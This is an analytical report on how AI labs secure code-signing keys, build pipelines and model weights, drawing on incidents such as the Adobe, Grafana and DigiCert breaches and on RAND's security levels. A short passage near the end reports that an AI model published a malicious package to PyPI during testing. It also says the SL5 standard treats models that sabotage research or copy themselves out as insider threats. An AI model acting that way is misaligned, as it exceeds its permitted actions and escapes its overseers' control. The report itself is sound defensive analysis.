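A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that creates a private key and keeps it inside. A program sends the HSM a file's hash, and the HSM returns a signature. Companies with many products often put a signing service in front of the HSM. Build systems send their requests to this service, which can pass them on or reject them.

An attack on Adobe in 2012 showed the weakness of this arrangement. Attackers broke into a build server that was allowed to request signatures and got two malicious programs signed as Adobe software, one of which extracted password hashes from Windows. *Adobe certification revocation for October 4th* (Esler, 2012) quotes Adobe's confirmation that the private key never left the HSM. The attackers had requested signatures the same way Adobe's legitimate builds did.

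Adobe had limited the server's permissions fairly carefully. The server could read the source code of only one product and could only request signatures from the signing system, but that was enough for the attackers to get their own files signed.

Adobe shut down the signing system and built a temporary one in which people checked offline that each file was a genuine Adobe product, according to SecurityWeek's *Adobe Revoking Code Signing Certificate Used To Sign Malware*. It then revoked the certificate for everything signed after 10 July. Adobe found that moving the certificate to Windows's untrusted certificate list didn't stop the malicious programs from running, so it is much better to refuse to sign a malicious program in the first place.

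A signing service that receives only a hash can't analyze what the file does, but it can require the file's provenance and check that a trusted build platform produced a file with that hash from the expected repository and branch. Adobe's attackers would have had no such record for their two programs unless they could also forge provenance on the build server. SLSA Build Level 3 is meant to prevent that forgery, but a genuine build that includes a malicious package would still pass the provenance check.

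### Two approvers and split keys

A service can also require two people to approve each release. LiteLLM's attacker got around a weakened version of this rule in October with two stolen tokens. The rule is stronger if each approver has to use a physical device, and if nobody can change the rule with the credentials they use to edit code. Approvers also need to see something they can judge, such as the list of changed dependencies, because they will probably approve the release if they see only a version number.

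Threshold signatures use cryptography to require several parties to sign. The developer divides the private key into shares and gives each to a different device or person. A set number of them must take part in each signature, which they can produce without putting the whole key together.

The simplest version uses RSA, a common signature system. To sign, a program raises the hash to a secret power, divides the result by a public number and keeps the remainder. In a toy example, the hash is 2, the secret power is 7 and the public number is 33. 2⁷ is 128, and dividing 128 by 33 leaves a remainder of 29, so the signature is 29.

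Suppose one device holds the number 3 and another holds 4. The first calculates 2³ = 8 and the second calculates 2⁴ = 16. Multiplying these gives 128 again, so the signature is still 29, although neither device held the secret power. To check it, a user raises 29 to the public power, 3, and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 2, the original hash. The signature is in the ordinary RSA form, so the developer can adopt this method without changing the software that checks it.

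Real keys are hundreds of digits long. More elaborate schemes let any two of three devices sign, so losing one device doesn't stop all releases, and an attacker has to compromise two of them. But if every device automatically signs whatever the build system sends, splitting the key only makes it harder to copy, which wouldn't have stopped Adobe's attackers because they didn't need a copy.

### Public logs of signatures

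A public log like Sigstore's can reveal an unauthorized signature but can't prevent one. Someone who copies a conventional key can also sign files offline without adding a log entry, and users' software can accept those signatures unless it requires an entry.

Apple's notarization records, which aren't public, gave OpenAI a similar check.

### Platform rules for signing keys

Some platforms have stricter rules than others for storing signing keys. The CA/Browser Forum, an industry group, sets standards for publicly trusted code-signing certificates, which developers use mainly for Windows software. Its current rules, *CSCBR 3.11.0*, require developers to keep the private keys in certified hardware, as they have had to since 1 June 2023. Developers can use their own device, a cloud provider's hardware or a signing service. Before that date, developers with ordinary certificates could also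 use an uncertified USB token or SD card if they kept it apart from the signing machine between sessions.

The company that issues the certificate must check the arrangement, for example by asking for a statement, signed by the device, that the key was created inside it and can't be exported. Signing services need hardware certified to a higher level and must authenticate each person or server that requests a signature. The key storage rules don't require these services to check where the file came from, so a company could follow the rules and remain open to an attack like the one on Adobe.

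The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) also cut the maximum life of a new certificate from 39 months to 460 days, starting on 1 March 2026.

Apple issues its own certificates for Mac apps and does not require developers to use special hardware. A developer who distributes an app outside the Mac App Store needs a Developer ID certificate. According to Apple's *Developer ID certificates*, each account can have up to five for apps and five for installers, and in general only the account holder can create them.

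In the traditional process, the private key is stored in the keychain on the developer's Mac. The developer can export the key and certificate together as a password-protected file. Apple's *Synchronizing code signing identities with your developer account* warns that anyone who has the file and learns or guesses the password can distribute software that appears to come from the developer. The file is easy to copy to a CI/CD system or store in a repository. Some of the OpenAI repositories that the TanStack attackers entered contained signing certificates.

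Some organizations keep the key in a hardware token. *The Care and Feeding of Developer ID*, an unofficial post by Quinn of Apple's developer support, calls this "a bit tricky" to set up but worthwhile. Apple's *Cloud-managed certificates* describes another option, in which Apple manages the certificate and signs apps remotely. The developer then has no key file to lose, but malware that took over an authorized account could presumably use it to have Apple sign a malicious app.

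An AI developer that releases the same app on Windows and Mac may protect its Windows signing key well but keep its Mac key in an ordinary file. Neither Apple's rules nor those for public certificate issuers cover keys like HashiCorp's, which had no certificate from Apple or a public issuer.

### Short-lived credentials

The OIDC tokens that npm and PyPI accept for trusted publishing can also replace stored cloud passwords. Each token names the repository, branch and workflow of the job that requested it from the CI/CD platform. The cloud service checks the platform's signature on the token and compares those details with its rules. If they match, the service gives the job a temporary credential, often valid for an hour or less.

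Short-lived credentials make stolen data much less useful to an attacker. Some of the keys stolen in March still worked in August, whereas a one-hour credential would have expired long before then.

But short lifetimes do little against malware that uses a token immediately, as TanStack's attacker did. The developer should let only the signing or publishing job request a token, and have the cloud service or registry reject tokens from any other workflow. If the rule accepts any workflow in the repository, malware in the build job may be able to get a credential.

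Short-lived certificates also don't help if criminals can keep getting new ones. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that sold signatures to other criminals, including ransomware gangs. The group set up hundreds of accounts and subscriptions on Microsoft's cloud and used Microsoft's signing service to create more than a thousand fraudulent certificates. Each certificate lasted only 72 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026).

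A signature can also keep working after its certificate expires. According to Apple's *Certificates*, users can still install a package signed with an expired certificate if a trusted timestamp shows when the developer signed it. To block malware that is already signed, the developer or issuer therefore has to revoke the certificate.

### The credential Grafana missed

The TanStack attack also hit Grafana Labs, which makes open-source monitoring software. According to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the malicious code ran on the company's self-hosted runners one minute after the first infected packages appeared on npm. The company replaced the credentials it thought the code had reached, but missed one.

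| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May, 19:21 | Malicious code runs and leaks credentials |
| 14 May, 07:21 | An attacker makes a first malicious change through an automated account, grafana-delivery-bot |
| 14 May, 13:28 | The attacker begins copying repositories |
| 15 May, 20:57 | The attacker publishes a ransom demand |
| 16 May, 08:30 | Grafana's security team learns of the demand |
| 16 May, 21:10 | Grafana finishes suspending all its GitHub apps |
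| 17 May, 23:23 | Grafana confirms that it has replaced or suspended the last credential the attacker might have reached |

The attacker used the missed credential to copy all of Grafana's repositories. Most of the code was already public, but the private repositories included internal tools and some business contacts' names and email addresses. Grafana refused to pay. It found no access to customers' production systems, and Mandiant found no evidence of tampering in the code that Grafana delivers to users.

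Grafana first responded selectively, relying on a list of exposed secrets that turned out to be incomplete. In its second response, it suspended every GitHub app, including those it had no particular reason to suspect, and dealt with the last credential about 39 hours after learning of the demand. LiteLLM made a similar change after its unrevoked key led to the October attack.

Grafana then froze all but critical code changes and deployments for more than eight days. Before a team could resume work on a repository, it had to review the repository fully and connect it to a token broker, a service that holds the powerful credentials and gives each job a short-lived one with only the permissions that job needs. If malware gets into a job again, it should have access to far fewer credentials, although the broker now needs strong protection.

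### Replacing a signing key

To replace (or "rotate") a key properly, a developer has to create a new one, move every system to it, tell users and disable the old one. Codecov had trouble with the first part of this after its breach, because it is hard to track when each key was created, where it is used and how to revoke it. It built an internal tool to record these details.

How soon to revoke the old key depends on how likely it is that an attacker has it. After the CI/CD service CircleCI warned customers of a security incident in January 2023, HashiCorp (2023) replaced every secret stored in or connected to CircleCI, though it had found no unauthorized access to its own systems. It planned to replace the key for its Linux packages on 23 January and revoke the old one on 24 April, which would give users three months to switch. In 2021, when HashiCorp knew that malware had been able to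 read its key, it revoked the key within a week of hearing from Codecov.

Revoking an Apple certificate too early may be even more disruptive than OpenAI's account of its own revocations suggests. According to Apple's page on Developer ID certificates, even apps that are already installed will no longer launch after the certificate is revoked.

Rotation can also confuse the people who check signatures most carefully. In an undated status notice, HashiCorp admitted that its website still showed the fingerprint of an old Linux key while the company was moving to a new one. A user who compared that fingerprint with the new key's would have had good reason to suspect an attack. If such mismatches happen often, users may start to ignore them.

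### Refusing unreviewed code at deployment

A stolen deployment credential normally lets an attacker run their own code in production. Google tries to prevent this with an internal system called Binary Authorization for Borg. Borg is the software that runs Google's services across its data centres. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes how the check works:

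1. An engineer proposes a code change, and at least one other engineer reviews it.
2. An isolated build system compiles the code and signs its provenance.
3. Someone asks Borg to run the program under a particular service's identity, which determines what data it can reach.
4. Borg compares the program and its configuration with that service's policy. It starts the program and gives it credentials only if they comply.

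By default, Google must be able to trace the program to source code in a specified part of its repository, and the configuration must go through the same review as code. The check applies even if the requester has permission to deploy. An attacker with the requester's credentials would still have to get malicious code through review or compromise the build system. Changing a policy also requires review, a protection that LiteLLM's approval rules lacked in October.

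Google's Binary Authorization system checks running programs against their policies at least once a day and alerts the service's owners if one no longer complies. SLSA grew partly out of this system. Lees and Chuvakin (2025), who work at Google Cloud, write that Google still uses it to verify where code came from.

The system is weaker against malicious dependencies. Google acknowledges that it often can't apply the same review to every change that outside developers make to open-source code. If an engineer imports a malicious version and a colleague approves it, a program built with it will still comply with the policy.

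Google also exempts some work from human review before deployment because such review doesn't suit it, including "iterative development of machine learning code". It uses other controls for this work but does not describe them. This exemption could matter a lot at an AI lab, where researchers may change training code many times a day on machines that can read and write the weights.

### Delays, emergencies and central targets

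Separate jobs, approvals and policy checks slow down releases, and engineers under pressure may relax them, as LiteLLM did just before the October attack. A planned emergency procedure is safer than relaxing them ad hoc. At Google, engineers can override the deployment check during an outage, but they must give a reason. The system keeps a snapshot of the code and notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service. An attacker could also misuse the override, but both teams would be notified.

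Emergency signing needs tighter limits than emergency deployment. A company can stop a program on its own servers within minutes, but a signed file may already be on thousands of users' computers, and revoking the certificate may also block the company's genuine apps. Keeping the second approver for signing, even in an emergency, seems worth the delay.

A central signing service also becomes an obvious target. SLSA recommends trusting a small number of platforms and concentrating security work on them, because every additional platform gives attackers another way in. But a single break-in can then affect every product, as it did when Adobe had to shut down its signing system.

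The companies that issue certificates have the same problem. In April 2026, an attacker posing as a customer sent a malicious file to the support chat of DigiCert, a major issuer. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* describes the file as a fake screenshot. SANS reports that the attacker obtained activation codes for some code-signing certificates and that criminals used a few of those certificates to sign malware. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates, according to Hackread's *Hackers Trick DigiCert Into Issuing Certificates Used to Sign Malware*. The customers' own hardware could not have prevented this, because the attacker didn't need their existing keys.

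A developer can limit the damage from a leaked key by using a different key for each product or platform. Because HashiCorp did this, it had to replace only one of its signing keys in 2021. Quinn instead advises creating as few Developer ID signing identities as possible, because each one could leak. That makes sense for keys stored in files. Keys in hardware are much harder to steal, so the case for separate keys is stronger there, with each key having its own rules about which jobs may use it.

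## What level of assurance do frontier labs need?

The attackers a lab expects determine how much protection it needs from its build dependencies. Moving a signing key to a separate job takes little work and helps against almost any attacker. Reviewing the source code of every package takes a huge amount of work, and makes sense only against attackers who could get past the easier defences.

Many discussions of this question use the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, defined in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND.

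### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and security staff at frontier AI companies. It identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, and estimated how likely different attackers were to succeed with each. It then defined each security level by the attackers a system at that level should be able to stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

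| Level | Attackers | Rough size of the operation | Main demands on outside software |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Check the software's reputation before adopting it |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Review suppliers' security and follow official guidance on secure development |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million | Keep an inventory of all software, and use as little outside code as possible near the weights |
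| SL4 | Leading state groups in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Run only approved applications, and require SLSA Level 3 for all software |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Use only software built in-house or by an extremely reliable source |

The sizes are rough upper limits. An insider at SL3 would have far fewer resources but much better access. RAND offers the measures as a starting point for security teams rather than a complete standard.

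The lower levels do little about malicious packages. Axios would have passed SL1's reputation check because it was one of the most popular packages on npm. SL2 adds reviews of suppliers, but a lab has no contract with most open-source maintainers and may not know who they are. SL2 also leaves out insider threats, which is a serious gap because a malicious package on an employee's laptop can do much of what the employee can do.

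SL3 is the first level that deals with this problem. RAND notes that measures against insiders also help against outsiders who have taken over an employee's device. At SL3, staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult. At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and nobody should be able to bypass that rule. LiteLLM's approval rules would not have met this requirement in October.

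SL3 also requires any supplier whose code could reach sensitive material to be about as secure as the lab itself. Applied literally to open-source software, this requirement would cover the laptop of every maintainer of every transitive dependency. A lab can't enforce that, so the practical way to comply is to run fewer packages on machines with access to sensitive material.

SL3's update deadlines conflict with a long waiting period before adopting new versions. Labs must install critical security updates within two days on employees' devices and within seven days on production systems. A lab that held back every new version for a week would miss the two-day deadline, so it would need an exception for security fixes.

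### The jump to SL4 and SL5

SL4 requires SLSA Level 3 for all software. That level doesn't cover an artifact's dependencies or malicious code from the supplier, so RAND says the lab must also verify the whole dependency tree.

Few open-source packages could meet this requirement today, since most have no provenance. A lab would probably have to rebuild most of its packages from source on its own Level 3 platform.

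SL4 also restricts sensitive devices to approved applications, which normally need a thorough security review. RAND expects popular machine learning platforms to fail such a review "because of their many dependencies". The lab would have to put great effort into securing these platforms or write its own.

The reference AI stack that Cesarano and Monperrus assembled has 11,508 transitive packages. If reviewing each one took a working day, the first review would take about 50 person-years, and every update would add more. AI models could do much of the reading, but *SL5 Standard for AI Security* warns that attackers may write code to mislead an AI reviewer.

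At SL5, the lab gives up most outside software. RAND suggests that it use programs built in-house, or developed or recommended by a source such as the national security community. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

The upper levels also rely on independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. RAND asks for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each layer, and the layers are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is 1 in 100 with two layers, 1 in 10,000 with four and 1 in 100 million with eight.

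This calculation can greatly underestimate the risk if the layers share a dependency. Suppose all eight layers run the same logging package, and a malicious version of it could disable every one. The chance of total failure is then at least the chance that someone compromises the package. If that chance is one in a thousand, the real risk is at least 100,000 times the calculated risk. A lab that counts its layers should therefore also check which packages they share.

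### What RAND's levels leave out

RAND's security levels measure protection against the theft of weights. The 2024 report does not cover tampering with a model or the security of source code and other assets, so a lab could reach SL4 for its weights and still store the signing key for its desktop app in an ordinary repository.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) fills part of this gap by adapting the five levels to the techniques and know-how behind a model. It lists 44 ways to obtain them. These insights are harder to lock away than weights because they are spread across source code, documents, experiments and people's memories. Internal repositories, like those attackers entered at OpenAI in May, are an obvious place for a thief to look.

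### Where the known attackers fit

RAND's categories describe operations, not groups, so one group can belong in different categories at different times.

TeamPCP appears to want money, and most of its malware collected credentials from anyone who installed it. RAND puts this kind of untargeted attack in the SL2 category, even when a capable group carries it out. But TeamPCP kept its campaign going for months, hijacked several projects' release systems and used credentials from one victim to reach the next, which is closer to the criminal operations at SL3.

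Criminals might not be able to run a frontier model themselves, but they could threaten to publish the weights or look for a buyer. If Lapsus$ sold Mercor's data to Chinese companies, as it claimed, a lab that defends only against criminals may also lose its secrets to whoever buys from them.

UNC1069, the group blamed for the Axios attack, is harder to assign to a security level. The two weeks it spent deceiving one maintainer fit well within SL3. However, the group has links to North Korea, and RAND cites allegations that the country spends 10% to 20% of its military budget, or about $400 million to $800 million, on cyber operations. UNC1069 might be able to get far more support for a target its government badly wanted.

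The group doesn't seem to have been looking for OpenAI's signing certificate, but a state-backed group with different orders might have used the same access to begin a deeper attack.

The xz backdoor depended on years spent gaining the project's trust, and nobody has publicly established who was behind it. RAND's experts assessed a similar tactic, in which an attacker trains someone to get a job at the target company. Assuming a typical technology company with only basic security, they put the chance of success below 20% for a criminal syndicate, at 40% to 60% for a standard state operation, and above 80% for a top-priority one. Becoming a maintainer may be even easier than getting hired, since open-source projects seldom do background checks.

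Secrecy also affects which defences work. A waiting period works well against malware that steals from everyone and is soon noticed, but not against a hidden backdoor like the one in xz. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Publicly known incidents are therefore much better evidence about criminals than about states.

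The open-market cost of an attack is also a misleading measure of a state's interest. RAND explains that states stockpile tools and unpublished software flaws that they can use many times, so one more target costs them relatively little.

Some future attackers may be AI models. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that one of its models had published a malicious package to PyPI during testing. The SL5 standard treats AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out as a form of insider threat. According to the standard, defences against states are likely to overlap substantially with defences against such models, but its first version has no measures specifically for AI models.

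### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project, published version 0.1 of the standard in March 2026. The task force thanks security leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, though this doesn't imply that they endorse everything in the standard. The task force wants frontier labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

The standard is mainly for labs that are close to fully automating AI research. At that point, the task force argues, a model's value comes more from its research inside the lab than from serving customers. This makes isolation much more practical, because a model that works only for the lab doesn't need a connection to the public.

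The standard covers more than RAND's original levels do. It is meant to prevent tampering and disruption as well as theft, and it protects research software and the data that goes into and out of a model.

It divides the lab's systems into two zones. The outer zone, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any outside network. Inside it, Weight Enclaves contain the systems that use the weights directly, including those for training and inference. Only code that the lab has tested and signed can run in an enclave, and researchers can't write and run code there interactively. AI models can run experiments with less thoroughly reviewed code, but only in confined environments outside the enclaves.

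Under these rules, a training job could not download Axios directly from npm. Anything from outside, including code, would first go to a separate staging area for automated screening, and people would review at least a sample of what the screening flagged. If a malicious package got through, it would have no internet connection to send out what it stole.

The lab might still approve and sign a package with well-hidden malicious code, which could then alter a model from inside the enclave. The standard acknowledges that reliably detecting hostile content is an unsolved research problem and that current methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

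The supply chain rules in version 0.1 deal mainly with hardware and incoming data because the task force chose to begin with measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and chips with new security features. The task force expects later versions to add many other controls. A lab can change its build system much faster than it can put up a building, so it has no reason to wait for the final standard.

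According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, labs' current best practices fall short of SL5 and, unless something changes, will probably still fall short when AI research becomes automated.

RAND has meanwhile become more hopeful about SL5 for a narrower use, running finished models. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) argues that companies could build SL5 data centres for this purpose today with proven technology. The centres would have limited connections, restricted physical access and fixed software. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because these restrictions make them unsuitable for most other uses.

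Freezing the software would make dependencies much easier to secure, because the lab could review one set of packages thoroughly and then stop accepting new ones. This is possible for a finished model that does one job, but not for a research team that changes its code every day.

### What companies have promised

AI companies publish safety frameworks that tie their level of security to how dangerous their models could be. They revise these frameworks often, so each version describes only what the company promised at the time.

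The ASL-3 protections that Anthropic activated in May 2025 were meant to stop criminal groups, ordinary insiders and state programmes that attack many targets with well-known methods. Sophisticated insiders, and states that targeted Anthropic specifically with new methods, were out of scope. An untargeted attack like the one on Axios would probably have been in scope, even with a state behind it, but a backdoor that a state had spent years preparing for use against Anthropic would not.

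Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework tied its security recommendations to RAND's levels, from about SL2 for several dangerous capabilities to SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. RAND's SL4 includes SLSA Level 3, so a company that followed it closely would also have to secure its builds. OpenAI's April 2025 framework set the company's own security standard for models with "High" capability.

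Google's *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* discusses builds in more detail and covers Google's internal deployment checks, SLSA, and provenance for models and data. The paper offers guidance but doesn't commit Google to a particular level of protection for its weights.

### What laws, codes and auditors require

The official documents vary in how closely they deal with builds.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law refers to cybersecurity practices in general and doesn't mention dependencies or builds, and a company could comply by accurately describing weak practices.

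The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies to state which attackers their security should stop. The list must include insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any others the company expects. A company therefore has to include capable states only if it expects one to attack it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is much more specific about software. Under its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), which RAND includes in SL2, organizations should check third-party components, secure their build tools and keep provenance records for their releases. In December 2025, NIST published a draft update for comment, *SSDF Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), which it planned to finish by 31 March 2026. A NIST presentation lists two new practices, one on continuous improvement and one on making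 software updates robust and reliable. The framework applies to all kinds of software and gives little guidance on how strong an attacker an organization should be able to stop.

Signatories to the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. According to Reuters, minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. If those standards mention only cybersecurity in general, an auditor could approve a lab without looking at its release jobs.

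A useful audit would test the builds directly. At SL4, RAND suggests testing the isolation by placing harmless software beside the weights and having it repeatedly try to contact the outside world. An auditor could similarly run a harmless test package in a build job and record which secrets it can read and which networks it can reach. The results would be more informative than a written policy, and the lab could repeat the test whenever it changed its release process.

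### Three views of how much is enough

The SL5 Task Force argues that labs should prepare now for attacks by the most capable states, mainly because some defences can't be added quickly. Chip designers, for example, must include security features before they finalize a chip's design, years before a lab can use it. A lab that waits until its models are dangerous enough to attract a top-priority operation won't have time to add these defences.

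*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, from the US think tank IFP, adds that market forces alone won't solve the problem, even though AI companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property. One reason to think so is that a company bears only part of the harm from a theft. If criminals used a stolen model to attack hospitals, most of the harm would fall on other people.

The companies' frameworks reflect a second view, that security should rise with a model's capabilities. This avoids spending heavily to protect a model that differs little from ones anyone can download. RAND recommends that labs generally get one security level working well before investing in the next, but that a lab that must move up several levels within a few years start early on the measures that take longest.

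The weakness of this approach is that capabilities can rise faster than security. A lab may discover that a new model needs SL4 when its build system is still at SL2. It would then have to delay the model or lower its standard, and competition would push it towards lowering the standard.

A third view is that a lab should protect a small core very strictly and use ordinary good practice elsewhere. The SL5 standard partly follows this idea with its Weight Enclaves, although its outer zone is far stricter than an ordinary office network.

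RAND's experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought that SL3 would be enough against any attacker, in which case labs would waste a great deal of money on SL4 and SL5. Others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If they are right, SL4 and SL5 would still stop weaker attackers, but labs should not rely on them to keep a model secret from a determined superpower.

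The experts also disagreed about how much security should restrict research. Some believed that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. At SL4, changes to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours so that several people can see them. The SL5 standard limits how much data can leave an enclave by network, so larger transfers would have to use encrypted physical media. The task force accepts that this might make training one model across several sites infeasible.

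Rules that are too burdensome can also fail in practice, as LiteLLM's release rule did in October. A lab that adopts SL5 on paper and then grants exceptions every week may be less secure than one that keeps to SL3.

### What each view would require

The table applies the three views to weights, signing keys and ordinary product code. Its requirements come from an analysis of the incidents and RAND's benchmarks, and nobody has officially adopted them.

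| | Prepare for states now | Rise with capability | Strict core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Isolated systems that run only reviewed and signed code, with most outside packages removed | SL3 for models that could cause serious harm, and SL4 before a model can automate AI research | Isolated systems for the most capable models, and SL3 for the rest |
| Signing keys | Keys in hardware, approval by several people, and matching builds from separately controlled systems | Separate signing jobs now, with hardware keys and rebuilds added as the products become more sensitive | The same protection as in the first column, for every key |
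| Ordinary product code | Source review and provenance for the whole dependency tree | Pinning and waiting periods now, with provenance checks added later | Pinning, waiting periods and builds that hold no valuable secrets |

The case for strict protection is strongest for signing keys. A signing job needs very few programs, so the lab can review them all, and researchers hardly notice the restrictions. An attacker with the key can put malware on a huge number of computers, so even a lab with harmless models has good reason to protect it. Scaling protection with model capability doesn't suit signing keys well, because the damage from a stolen key depends more on how many people use the app than on how capable the model is.

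A full review is hardest to justify for ordinary product code, because it has the most packages and changes constantly. But some products need more review than most. A coding assistant, for example, can read its users' source code and may be able to use their credentials, so a state might attack it to reach the companies that use it. For such products, a lab should at least remove unnecessary packages and have someone examine every change to the rest before a release.

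The main difficulty for weights is deciding where the core ends. Inference is the easier case because a lab can strip down the server and change it rarely, though a lab that uses vLLM would have a lot of code to remove or review.

Training code is much harder to isolate because researchers change it often. Putting all of it in the strict core would slow research, but if the lab leaves it outside, a malicious package could change a model before the later protections apply. One compromise is to let researchers experiment freely on small models, and to require reviewed code and a fixed set of packages for the large training runs that produce a model for release. The lab would then review its packages once per large run, which is far less work than reviewing them for every experiment.
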